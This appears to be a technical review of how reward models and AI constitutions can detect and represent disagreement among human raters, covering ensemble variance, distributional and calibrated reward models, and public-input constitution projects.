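*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that ensemble disagreement may not measure missing knowledge either. Young constructed a problem in which the answer to a test question is affected by a hidden fact that the training data contain no information about. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 on an entropy scale, however long training lasted. Young then trained ensembles of eight small networks. The uncertainty estimated from their disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 by the end, because the networks had all learned the same hedged prediction without discovering the hidden fact.

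Young also analysed linear models with more adjustable parameters than training examples. Many parameter settings fit the data perfectly, and training brings each model to one near its random starting point. Doubling the scale of the starting values quadruples the variance of the ensemble's predictions, even though the data and the true uncertainty stay the same. These are simple cases, and Young places practical ensembles somewhere between them. Still, they are a good reason not to reuse a disagreement threshold from one training recipe with another.

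The same paper separates uncertainty that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only different data would remove. If every rater in a city's dataset is a driver, a million more ratings from drivers may reveal nothing about what people without a car prefer, but a few ratings from those people would help immediately. Recording which population each rater belongs to would also reduce uncertainty, because it makes part of the apparently random variation between raters predictable.

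### Separating divergence from training noise

Developers can combine the two approaches by training a small ensemble for each population. The law of total variance, a standard result in statistics, then splits the spread of all the models' outputs into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group means

The part within groups is training noise, because those models learned from the same population. The part between groups is the estimate of divergence.

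The example in the table below has two prompts, with two populations and two training runs for each. Each number is a score gap, r(A) − r(B), so a positive number means that the model scores answer A higher. The first prompt is about car-free streets, and the second is about an obscure parking-permit rule that few rated answers mention.

| Prompt | People without a car | Drivers | Variance within groups | Variance between groups | Total |
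|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-free streets | 1.9, 2.1 | −2.1, −1.9 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.01 |
| Parking-permit rule | 2, −2 | 2, −2 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

On car-free streets, the mean gap is 2 for people without a car and −2 for drivers. Each run is 0.1 from its group's mean, so the variance within each group is 0.1² = 0.01. Each group mean is 2 from the overall mean of zero, so the variance between the groups is 2² = 4. On the permit rule, both groups have a mean of zero and each run is 2 away from it, so all the variance is within the groups.

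The total is almost the same for both prompts, but the disagreement comes from two populations with opposite preferences in the first and from models that make conflicting predictions for the same group in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, one run predicts that 88% of drivers would choose answer A on the permit rule and the other predicts 12%, so at least one of them must be badly wrong.

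The divergence measure in bits separates the prompts in the same way if developers average each group's probabilities across runs before comparing the groups. It gives about 0.47 bits for car-free streets and zero for the permit rule. With only one run per group, it could also give about 0.47 bits for the permit rule, if the drivers' run happened to give −2 and the other group's run gave 2.

### The bias from few training runs

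Averaging over two runs reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose the two populations have identical preferences about the permit rule, and each run is equally likely to produce a gap of 2 or −2. The true variance between groups is zero, but the group means still contain some training noise, so the estimated variance averages 2 with one run per group, 1 with two, and 0.2 with ten.

If there are G equally weighted groups with k runs each, developers can correct for the bias as follows:

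corrected variance between groups = observed variance between groups − (1 − 1/G) × W / k

Here W is the average variance within groups, calculated by dividing each group's sum of squared distances by k − 1 instead of k. The smaller divisor is necessary because runs lie closer to their own average than to the average of all the runs developers might have made. For car-free streets, W is 0.02 and the corrected figure is 3.995, almost unchanged. For the permit rule, W is 8, so the correction subtracts 2 from zero, and developers would treat the negative result as zero.

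The correction works on average but can fail on individual prompts. In the example with identical populations, there is a one in eight chance that both runs in one group give 2 and both runs in the other give −2. Because the runs within each group agree, the formula subtracts nothing, and training noise looks exactly like firm divergence. With five runs per group, the chance falls to one in 512. Developers who cannot do that many runs could estimate the noise across many similar prompts instead of from two runs on each one.

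Changing only the random seed also misses error from the choice of raters. If a population's data come from a few dozen unusual raters, every run for that population will learn their peculiarities, which will then count as divergence between populations. It would be better to draw a new sample of the population's raters for each run, with repeats allowed. Developers could also divide all the raters into random groups and train models on those. Models trained on real populations should diverge more than models trained on the random groups.

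Output layers on a shared base, like those of Banerjee and colleagues, would make so many runs practical. But the 2023 results suggest that a shared base hides some of the training noise, so the correction would be too small. The study in which African American, LGBTQ and control pools rated news comments trained only one model per pool, so its results cannot show how much of the divergence between the models was noise.

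### Different remedies for different disagreements

Training noise is a reason to collect more ratings. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) uses it to decide when to request new labels. Each member of an ensemble picks the best of 20 answers to a prompt. If the picks vary widely, the system requests a new label for a pair of those answers. Otherwise, it uses the ensemble's prediction. In tests on two small language models, this generally gave better results than three other methods with the same number of labels.

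Earlier evidence was less encouraging. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble's members were too similar. The benefit probably depends on how the ensemble is built.

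*AERO* also discards pairs of answers that the members, on average, rate close to a toss-up, on the grounds that such comparisons are inherently ambiguous and would teach the chatbot little. For a single model, the cut-off corresponds to a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. But a pooled model's prediction for an evenly divided city is also 0.5, so the filter would remove the car-free streets pair along with pairs that nobody cares about. This would at least avoid training the chatbot to take a side, though it would not teach the chatbot to present both.

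Other methods treat disagreement between people as a fault in the reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) measures ensemble disagreement and the variance between annotators separately, then lowers the reward for both. This is reasonable in Singha's experiments, which used simulated annotators with grid worlds and simulated robots, because disagreement there suggests an unclear goal. In a second set of experiments, Banerjee and colleagues asked language models to estimate the range of scores that a diverse population would give a text for its style. They treated a wide range as high variance, so the chatbot they were training stayed closer to its starting behaviour where people were likely to disagree.

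Keeping a chatbot close to its starting behaviour is cautious, but it does not necessarily make the chatbot's answers balanced. If the starting chatbot recommends car-free streets to everyone, a penalty on contested questions would help preserve that one-sided answer. More ratings would not remove the conflict between groups either, though they would measure it more precisely.

A balanced answer can be just as unsuitable when the spread in scores comes from training noise. The ten reward models' scores for the Superman answer varied widely, but a chatbot that presented several views on who created the character would be inventing a controversy. Developers should therefore check the variance within groups first and collect more ratings where it is high. If the models within each group give similar scores and the groups still differ, a balanced answer may be appropriate, but developers should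 first check that the groups are not simply reacting to answer length or disagreeing about the facts.

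## The case for predicting the spread of opinion without group labels

A reward model can also learn directly how much raters' judgements of an answer vary, so developers would not have to choose which groups to model. In the city where drivers are equally common among young and old, neither models of the two age groups nor an ordinary ensemble would reveal the split over car-free streets. A model of the spread of opinion should predict widely varying scores for an answer that recommends many more car-free streets, whichever traits the developers recorded.

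People with identical recorded traits can disagree sharply, and Halpern and colleagues raise two further, practical objections to fixed groups. First, preferences depend on context, so residents who agree about traffic may disagree about religion. Second, narrower groups might be more consistent, but they may provide too few ratings to train a model.

Dropping the groups has a price. The spread does not show who disagrees, and ordinary preference data may not be enough to measure it.

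### Hidden context is broader than group membership

A rater's income, as in the Pell Grant example, is one kind of hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues list several others. Raters may follow different criteria, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or know something that the data omit, such as the date. They may also choose inconsistently.

Because it doesn't use group labels, a model that predicts the spread of opinion can reveal a division that no developer thought to record. For the same reason, it can predict a wide spread for an answer that raters judged carelessly or read in different ways. Like divergence between group reward models, a wide spread is only a reason to suspect that a question is contested.

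### Predicting a range of scores

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer and how common each score is. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions.

The mean-and-variance version predicts an average score, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is the typical distance from that average. It assumes that the scores for an answer follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The probability of preferring answer A to answer B is then

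P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z. If A's average is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is 0.76. If both standard deviations are 3, it is only 0.59. Training uses the same kind of penalty as for an ordinary reward model, but adjusts the averages and the standard deviations together.

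The categorical version predicts how often each score on a fixed list occurs. Unlike a bell curve, it can represent two opposing camps. The table shows invented predictions for two answers about car-free streets.

| Answer | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a broad expansion | 45% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 45% | 3 | 3.6 |
| Describes the main options | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 3 | 0.2 |

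The two answers have the same mean, and the model predicts that raters would split evenly between them. Only the variance shows that people disagree far more about the recommendation than about the description.

Unlike the disagreement inside an ensemble, this spread should stay wide however many ratings developers collect, as long as the raters really differ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested whether their models could detect hidden context in a public dataset. Raters had judged half the pairs of answers for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the models did not receive the criterion. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in predicted scores came from differences between the answers:

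r² = variance of the answers' means / (variance of the answers' means + average variance within answers)

A lower r² means that hidden context accounts for more of the variation.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions gave the lowest r² for the combined data, so mixing the criteria had a measurable effect. However, r² describes a whole dataset, and a developer who wants to flag prompts needs a reliable estimate of the spread for each prompt. The two versions also gave quite different values for the same data, so the estimated spread depends heavily on the form of the model.

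### Why pairwise choices may not determine the spread

Pairwise choices cannot determine the noise scale in the Bradley-Terry formula. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that the mean-and-variance version has a similar problem. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

A single multiplier for the whole dataset would do little harm, because it would not change which answers have the widest spread. But raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own multiplier without changing any predicted choice. A standard deviation of 3 on one prompt might then mean no more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 on another. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to flag every prompt above one threshold.

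Evenly split pairs are even less informative, because the formula gives 0.5 whenever two answers have the same mean, whatever their standard deviations. An even split is therefore consistent with both mild and intense disagreement, though comparisons with other answers to the same prompt may help distinguish them.

Fang and colleagues solve the problem with two extra labels for each answer, which they call anchors. One records whether the answer's quality reaches a lower threshold, t₁, and the other whether it reaches a higher threshold, t₂. Suppose raters judge whether an answer is at least "acceptable" and whether it is "excellent". The share of raters who say yes to each question gives two equations for the two unknowns:

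σ = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = t₁ + σ × z₁

Here Φ(z₁) is the share calling the answer at least acceptable, and Φ(z₂) is the share calling it excellent. With thresholds of 0 and 2, the results for two invented answers are as follows.

| At least acceptable | Excellent | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 16% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 40% | 1 | 3.9 |

The model's formula predicts an even split if these two answers are compared directly. The extra labels show that opinions vary much more about the second answer.

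In simulations where Fang and colleagues knew the true means and standard deviations, their model recovered both when it had the extra labels. They also trained models on MultiPref, a dataset of real preferences. On a common benchmark for reward models, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model was right 71.7% of the time, and a model that predicted variance was right 73.2% of the time. With the extra labels, accuracy rose to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on the source of the labels. But on a second benchmark, the Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%, higher than two of the versions with extra labels, which scored 56.3% and 58.2%.

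These benchmarks test whether a model predicts the preferred answer, not whether it correctly estimates the spread of human opinion. The extra labels for the real datasets also came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges. These models gave each answer one overall score, which the researchers compared with the two thresholds. An answer that half the public loves and half hates might receive a middling score, so these labels contain little direct evidence about how much people differ.

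Several people could label each answer instead, but people use rating scales differently. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) gives the example of one viewer who rates three films 1, 4 and 7 out of 10 and another who rates them 7, 8 and 9. Both rank the films in the same order, but with a threshold of 5 they would appear to disagree about two of the three. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave an extreme score (1 or 5) 10% of the time, and another 81%. Developers would need to correct for such habits before treating variation in the labels as disagreement.

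### Matching the share of people who prefer each answer

Halpern and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by using only the order in which a reward function ranks answers. They train a small set of reward functions and give them weights that add up to one. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers to a prompt, the weighted share of functions that prefer one answer equals the share of people who prefer it. They call this set an ensemble, but its members learn to reproduce differences between people instead of differing by chance.

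They measure how far a set falls short as follows:

error = average of (share of functions preferring A − share of people preferring A)²

The average covers prompts and pairs of answers drawn from a starting chatbot. A set is ε-pairwise calibrated if this error is at most ε.

For example, suppose a city's residents rank three proposals for car-free streets in the following ways:

- 50% prefer a broad expansion to exemptions, and exemptions to current access.
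- 30% prefer exemptions to current access, and current access to a broad expansion.
- 20% prefer current access to exemptions, and exemptions to a broad expansion.

The next table compares the residents with three possible sets of functions. The single function uses the most common ranking. The set of two gives equal weight to the two most common rankings, and the set of three uses all the rankings with their true weights.

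| Share preferring the first proposal | Residents | One function | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion over exemptions | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Broad expansion over current access | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Exemptions over current access | 80% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Average squared error | – | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0 |

With two functions, the only remaining error is the missing 20% who prefer current access to exemptions.

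### How many functions a set needs

Halpern and colleagues prove that an error of ε requires at most about 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up. They draw k people at random, as in an opinion poll, and give each person a reward function that reproduces their rankings. If a share p of the population prefers an answer, the share in the sample has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k. This is never more than 1/(4k), so at least one possible sample must have an average error that low.

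Twenty-five functions are enough for an error of 0.01, or a typical miss of about ten percentage points, regardless of the size of the population.

A low average error can hide failures on contested questions. Suppose people split evenly on 2% of pairs, and every function scores the same answer higher in each of those pairs. The squared error is 0.25 on each one, but this adds only 0.005 to the average. A set of functions could therefore meet the 0.01 target without flagging any of the evenly split pairs, so developers should check those pairs separately.

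The proof also does not provide a practical way to find the functions, because developers never have people's complete rankings. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless a famous conjecture in computer science (P ≠ NP) is false. The problem is NP-hard even for a single prompt when the developer knows the exact share of people who hold each preference. This result applies only to perfect calibration, so an approximate method may still work well.

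### Training a calibrated set

Halpern and colleagues train the functions one at a time:

1. Collect several raters' choices for each pair, and keep the share who preferred each answer instead of only the majority choice.
2. Train one reward model to match these shares.
3. For each pair, subtract the current set's share from the raters' share.
4. Train another reward model on these remaining errors, without changing the earlier models.
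5. Recalculate the weights of all the models, then repeat from the third step until another model no longer helps.

If the first model ranks a broad expansion above exemptions but only 50% of raters do, the remaining error is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. This negative error pushes the next model towards the opposite ranking.

The researchers tested this method on four datasets. For each, they trained eight models from 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, an openly available language model. Three of the datasets had an average of between 3.5 and 7.6 human raters per pair, and the fourth used ten AI reward models instead of people. On new prompts, sets of two to four models had a lower error than any single function that always picks one answer could achieve. The improvement tapered off at around six models.

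This is a fairly easy standard to beat. A function that must pick a side has an error of 0.25 on an evenly split pair, while an ordinary pooled model could predict a probability of 0.5 and have no error. The experiment shows that a few models can reproduce much of the disagreement between raters, but not that they do so better than a pooled model's probabilities.

The training shares are also rough estimates. With four raters, an evenly divided population produces a unanimous result one time in eight.

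Halpern and colleagues checked that the models in each set ranked answers differently, but different rankings need not reflect different values. When one of their examples asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the answers that five of the models preferred were all cautious and differed mainly in tone and emphasis.

### What pairwise shares leave out

Different populations can produce exactly the same pairwise shares. The next table describes two imaginary cities.

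| Ranking, from best to worst | City 1 | City 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad expansion, exemptions, current access | 50% | 0% |
| Current access, exemptions, broad expansion | 50% | 0% |
| Exemptions, broad expansion, current access | 0% | 50% |
| Current access, broad expansion, exemptions | 0% | 50% |

In both cities, residents split evenly on every pair of proposals. But everyone in City 1 ranks exemptions second, so exemptions might be a workable compromise. In City 2, half the residents rank exemptions first and half rank them last.

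A calibrated set trained on City 2 could contain the two rankings from City 1 and still have no error. Halpern and colleagues accept this limit because they aim to find any set that matches the shares, not to reconstruct the groups behind them. Developers therefore cannot assume that each function represents the view of a real group. They would know that people are split, but not whose concerns a balanced answer should cover.

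Rankings of three answers would distinguish the two cities. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) makes the general case for collecting such rankings when raters' differences are unrecorded. Extra assumptions can also help. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) studies when an analyst can tell errors from real differences in preference, and shows that the analyst can recover the preferences behind the choices if there are only a few of them. That assumption may be reasonable for one street plan, but it is harder to defend for every question people might ask a chatbot.

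Anonymous data also make it harder to correct an unrepresentative pool of raters. Suppose only 5% of the college-admissions chatbot's raters come from low-income families. If 95% of those raters want information about the Pell Grant, compared with 5% of the others, fewer than 10% of all raters want it. A calibrated set would reproduce that small share. Separate models for the two income groups would still diverge strongly, if developers had enough low-income raters to train one.

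### Linking choices without recording groups

Anonymous choices cannot show whether a split reflects lasting differences between people, even for one pair of answers. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that an even split is compatible with several situations, including the three below.

| Situation | Two different raters disagree | One rater gives different answers when asked twice | Raters who would decline to choose |
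|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses inconsistently | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

No analysis of anonymous forced choices can reliably distinguish these situations. A calibrated set has the same limitation, because its functions would split evenly in all three.

Asking the same raters twice reveals the firm camps. Saravanan and colleagues measure persistent disagreement as twice the difference between the first two percentages, which gives 1 for the firm camps and 0 for the other two rows. Letting raters decline to choose distinguishes those two. In simulations with three such types of question, anonymous choices identified the right type little better than chance. Only combining repeated questions with an option to decline reliably identified all three. The researchers have not tested this on human raters,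 who might remember and repeat their first choice.

Developers may not have to repeat every question, which would be expensive. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that common statistical methods cannot reliably estimate the variance of preferences across types of people from anonymous choices. It also shows that knowing which pairs of choices came from the same person is enough, even if the two choices concern different prompts. Developers train a model to predict the probability that one person would make both choices, then use it to estimate how often the same person would choose A in two separate comparisons of A and B.

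Suppose raters answer the same question twice and half of all choices favour A. If each rater chooses at random, the probability that a rater chooses A both times is 0.25. If half the raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, it is 0.5. Developers can estimate how much of the split comes from stable differences between people by seeing where the observed rate falls between these two values. To match each rater's answers, they need only a random identifier, not age, income or any other trait.

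Stable differences may still be differences of taste. A rater who always prefers shorter answers, for example, would be consistent. Saravanan and colleagues explicitly avoid treating all persistent disagreement as a meaningful difference in values.

### Reproducing a split is not always the right response

Developers can use a predicted spread without flagging prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried ranking each answer by a score near the bottom of its predicted range, instead of by its average, on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. With the categorical version, the share of cases in which the harmful answer ranked higher fell from 32.1% to 13.4%, while the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. On a contested question, the same rule would favour answers that few people strongly dislike, which might be balanced but might also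 be vague.

Halpern and colleagues suggest several uses for a calibrated set, including training a separate chatbot on each function and choosing between them in proportion to the weights. However, they warn that pairwise calibration may be unsuitable for highly contested or sensitive issues, where they consider a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, often safer than mirroring the population. They add that an answer that seems neutral can have a hidden bias in its framing. On such issues, a calibrated set may be more useful for detecting that opinion is split than for deciding which side a user hears.

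## The case for letting the public mark what is contested in a written constitution

Group reward models, ensembles and models of the spread of opinion all infer disagreement from raters' choices between answers. A more direct approach is to ask people which principles a chatbot should follow, then write down which ones they share and which they dispute. Anyone could read the result and object to it. For example, a driver could dispute a sentence about car-free streets more easily than a divergence of 0.71 bits.

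Developers can already train a chatbot on such a document. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model first revises its own answers to fit a list of principles, called a constitution, and learns from the revisions. A grader model then compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. These picks replace human raters' choices in training a reward model, and the remaining steps resemble ordinary RLHF. As *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues, the public can understand and debate written principles much more easily than the "opaque choices" of paid raters.

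A written list of principles can make disputes equally visible, but only if it includes the disputed principles, which the first large experiment left out.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked members of the public to help write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the resulting model, which the researchers believe was the first large language model trained on principles from a public process. The 1,002 participants were a representative sample of US adults by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers admitted only people who already knew something about generative AI. In pilots without this filter, many people submitted confused or off-topic statements.

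Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote 21 statements to start the process. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

Polis places participants with similar voting records close together on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into clusters. Here it found two opinion groups, with 708 and 386 members before the researchers removed invalid participants. Grouping people by their votes avoids one weakness of group reward models, because nobody has to guess in advance whether driving or age matters more. But Polis used the same two groups for every statement, so it could still miss a dispute that divided people within both groups.

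### Group-aware consensus

To choose principles, Huang and colleagues scored each statement by its group-aware consensus. This is the product, across the opinion groups, of each group's estimated probability of agreeing with the statement. With two groups, A and B, the formula is:

group-aware consensus = P(agree, group A) × P(agree, group B)

Each probability is roughly the share of a group's votes on the statement that are "Agree", so a "Pass / Unsure" vote lowers it as much as a "Disagree" vote. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, recommends adding one to the "Agree" votes and two to the total votes. If only three members of a group have voted and all three agree, the estimate is then 4/5 instead of 1.

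Multiplying the probabilities gives each group something close to a veto. If 95% of group A but only 10% of group B agree with a statement, its score is below 0.1, however large group A is. An ordinary majority vote would adopt the statement if group A were big enough.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, so that they could compare models trained on two documents of similar length. The effective cut-off, a score of 0.723, therefore came from the length of Anthropic's document and not from a judgement about how much agreement a principle needs.

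The next table shows the formula's results for five invented statements, with group A making up 65% of voters and group B 35%. The last column shows the divergence formula's results for the two groups' votes, with the groups weighted equally.

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All voters who agree | Group-aware consensus | Result | Difference between groups (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 60% | 85% | 0.59 | Left out | 0.19 |
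| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | Left out | 0 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included | 0 |
| 100% | 73% | 91% | 0.73 | Included | 0.15 |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.04 | Left out | 0 |

The first statement fails even though about 85% of all voters support it, because support is much lower in group B than in group A. The formula is meant to protect minorities in this way. The second fails even though the groups don't differ, because too few voters in either group support it. Some of the other voters may have been unsure. The fourth passes despite a gap of 27 percentage points between the groups.

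Whether a statement scores above or below the cut-off therefore does not show whether it is contested between groups. The formula combines the level of support with the difference between groups, which is reasonable for choosing widely acceptable principles, but a developer who wanted to mark disputes would need to report the two separately. The score also depends on how many groups the clustering produces.

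Huang and colleagues also calculated a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the shares of voters who agree and disagree. It is 0 if everyone votes the same way and 1 if agreement and disagreement are equal. The median was 0.25, or a split of 87.5% to 12.5% if nobody passes, and they concluded that participants mostly agreed about how a chatbot should behave. But the index pools votes from all the groups. If nobody passed on the statements in the table, it would be 0.31 for the first and 0.50 for the second, so the second would look more polarised even though the groups do not differ on it.

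### The principles that disappeared

Two opposed statements failed for lack of consensus across the groups. One would have had the AI place "the interests of the collective or common good over individual preferences or rights", and the other would have had it favour "personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Both were among the 21 starting statements, and the researchers had written them and tagged them in advance as potentially controversial.

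Huang and colleagues list the disputed statements separately from those that had little support overall, such as "AI should be an ordained minister". They could therefore tell at least some disputed statements from unpopular ones, but they left both kinds out of the training principles and did not use the disagreement to mark contested questions.

This lost information a chatbot could have used. The conflict between the common good and individual liberty resembles the one between a resident who wants quieter streets for everyone and a resident who depends on a car. If the constitution had kept the pair and marked it as contested, it might have led the chatbot to be careful with car-free streets and many similar questions.

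Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* contains 75 principles, none of which marks a subject as contested. Several call for balance. One favours the answer that best presents information "that reflects all sides of a situation", and another favours acknowledging more than one correct answer. During training, the grader model still has to identify which situations have several reasonable sides, the problem that marking was supposed to solve.

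### What the trained model did

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two were almost equally accurate on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, which several participants had raised in their statements.

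The public model also treated political questions differently. On a test that compares a model's answers with those of US survey respondents, it matched every political group two to three percentage points less well than the model trained on Anthropic's principles did. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. But it was more willing to answer questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model declined to take a view.

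That is roughly the distinction between contested questions and settled facts that a developer would want, and it came from general principles about objectivity and evidence. Support for this is thin, though, because the researchers chose prompts they expected to separate the models and had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. Declining to give an opinion is also less useful than setting out the main positions.

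Anthropic's own account of the project, *Collective Constitutional AI*, also says the researchers probably made a mistake by training both models on the same prompts, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. Marking a principle as disputed could likewise teach a model little unless the training prompts raised the dispute.

### Comparing the public's views with OpenAI's rules

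For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of voting on rules. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which the ideal answer might be a matter of opinion, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

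Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of acceptable speech, namely political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures how often people agree with a document, so it does not show how much they disagree with one another. Suppose everyone in one crowd makes the same choices, and those choices match the ranker's in 80% of comparisons. In a second crowd, every comparison splits people, with 80% siding with the ranker and 20% opposing it. Both crowds agree with the ranker 80% of the time, but only people in the second disagree with one another. The clusters of disagreement with the Model Spec are therefore good places to look for contested questions, but in some of them most of the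 public may simply want a different rule.

The figure also depends on how the ranker interprets the rules. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec leaves room for interpretation, that a different reasoning model might rank the answers differently, and that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings.

OpenAI used the results to propose changes to the Model Spec. Like the public constitution, the proposals focused on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI adopted some after internal review, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. It left disagreements among participants for future research but acknowledged that on some matters no single default would satisfy everyone.

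### Asking for reasons

A person's choice between two answers often has several possible explanations. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, give the example of a user who wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" Both answers politely asked what this meant. A rater preferred the longer one because the shorter one seemed dismissive, partly for asking the user to rephrase the question in English. A developer who saw only this choice might conclude that people like detail.

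People's reasons could help separate contested questions from differences of taste by showing, for example, whether drivers and people without a car are weighing access against clean air or just reacting to an answer's length.

Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned such explanations into a dataset. They used criteria collected from OpenAI's 1,000 or so participants, who had rated what an answer to a given prompt should do or avoid. Ratings ran from −10 to 10, and participants could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The researchers released them in two forms:

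- CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per prompt, including those that conflict.
- CoVal-core keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt, which must be compatible with one another.

On a prompt about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, participants rated presenting arguments on both sides positively and, on average, rated taking a clear, one-sided stance negatively. They said directly that they wanted a balanced answer, which a ranking or a score could not have shown as plainly.

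### What the shorter version loses

Another prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In CoVal-full, one positively rated criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core contains neither, so a developer who read only this shorter version would not know that participants had disagreed about religion. The shorter version can also drop conditions. On basic income, one participant's criterion was to stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming, but the criterion in CoVal-core is simply to give the pros and cons.

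Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria on new answers to 140 of the prompts. They asked 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study, to rank three answers to each prompt. With both CoVal-full and CoVal-core, people preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time. The researchers also compared the scores with the average of people's rankings for each prompt. CoVal-full scores put 75% of pairs of answers in the same order as the average ranking, and CoVal-core scores put 76% in the same order.

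The test could hardly have detected any harm from removing the conflicting criteria, because an average ranking also removes disagreement. All three answers were also versions of the one that the original participants had liked best, so they may not have differed on the disputed points. On the original answers, which a model had written to represent different points of view, the full version did slightly better, matching 61% of pairs against 58%.

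Even CoVal-full hides disagreement once developers turn it into a score, because a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The table gives invented examples.

| Ratings of the criterion | Average rating | Number of raters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All give 8 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Half give 8 and half give −8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| All give 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
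| Its author gives 8 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

As in a pooled reward model, a criterion that splits people evenly and strongly has no more effect than one that nobody cares about. A criterion that only its author has rated can count for half as much as one with 16 enthusiastic supporters. The scoring formula hides the division, which the individual ratings would reveal. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that on divided prompts, the dataset is most useful for finding the criteria behind the disagreement and for reporting results by subgroup.

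### Writing disagreement into the constitution

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, propose keeping disputed principles in the document. They have in mind a national AI model, such as one for Denmark, whose constitution citizens and developers would revise repeatedly. A deliberative body, ideally a joint committee of citizens and developers, would give each provision one of three labels:

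- A settled provision is one that the body can write down without serious objection. Most provisions should be settled, including those based on human rights.
- A contested provision has a main version and at least one minority version. Each version carries a record of who proposed it and why, and all have the same standing.
- An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves a matter open until someone uses the model in a particular setting. For example, it might require the model to obey whichever country's law applies, without settling conflicts between legal systems.

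Any participant can propose that a provision is contested, but has to show that the disagreement passes three tests. It must persist after informed deliberation, so that it does not just reflect missing information. It must be shared by a constituency, not only by scattered individuals. It must concern values rather than facts that evidence could settle.

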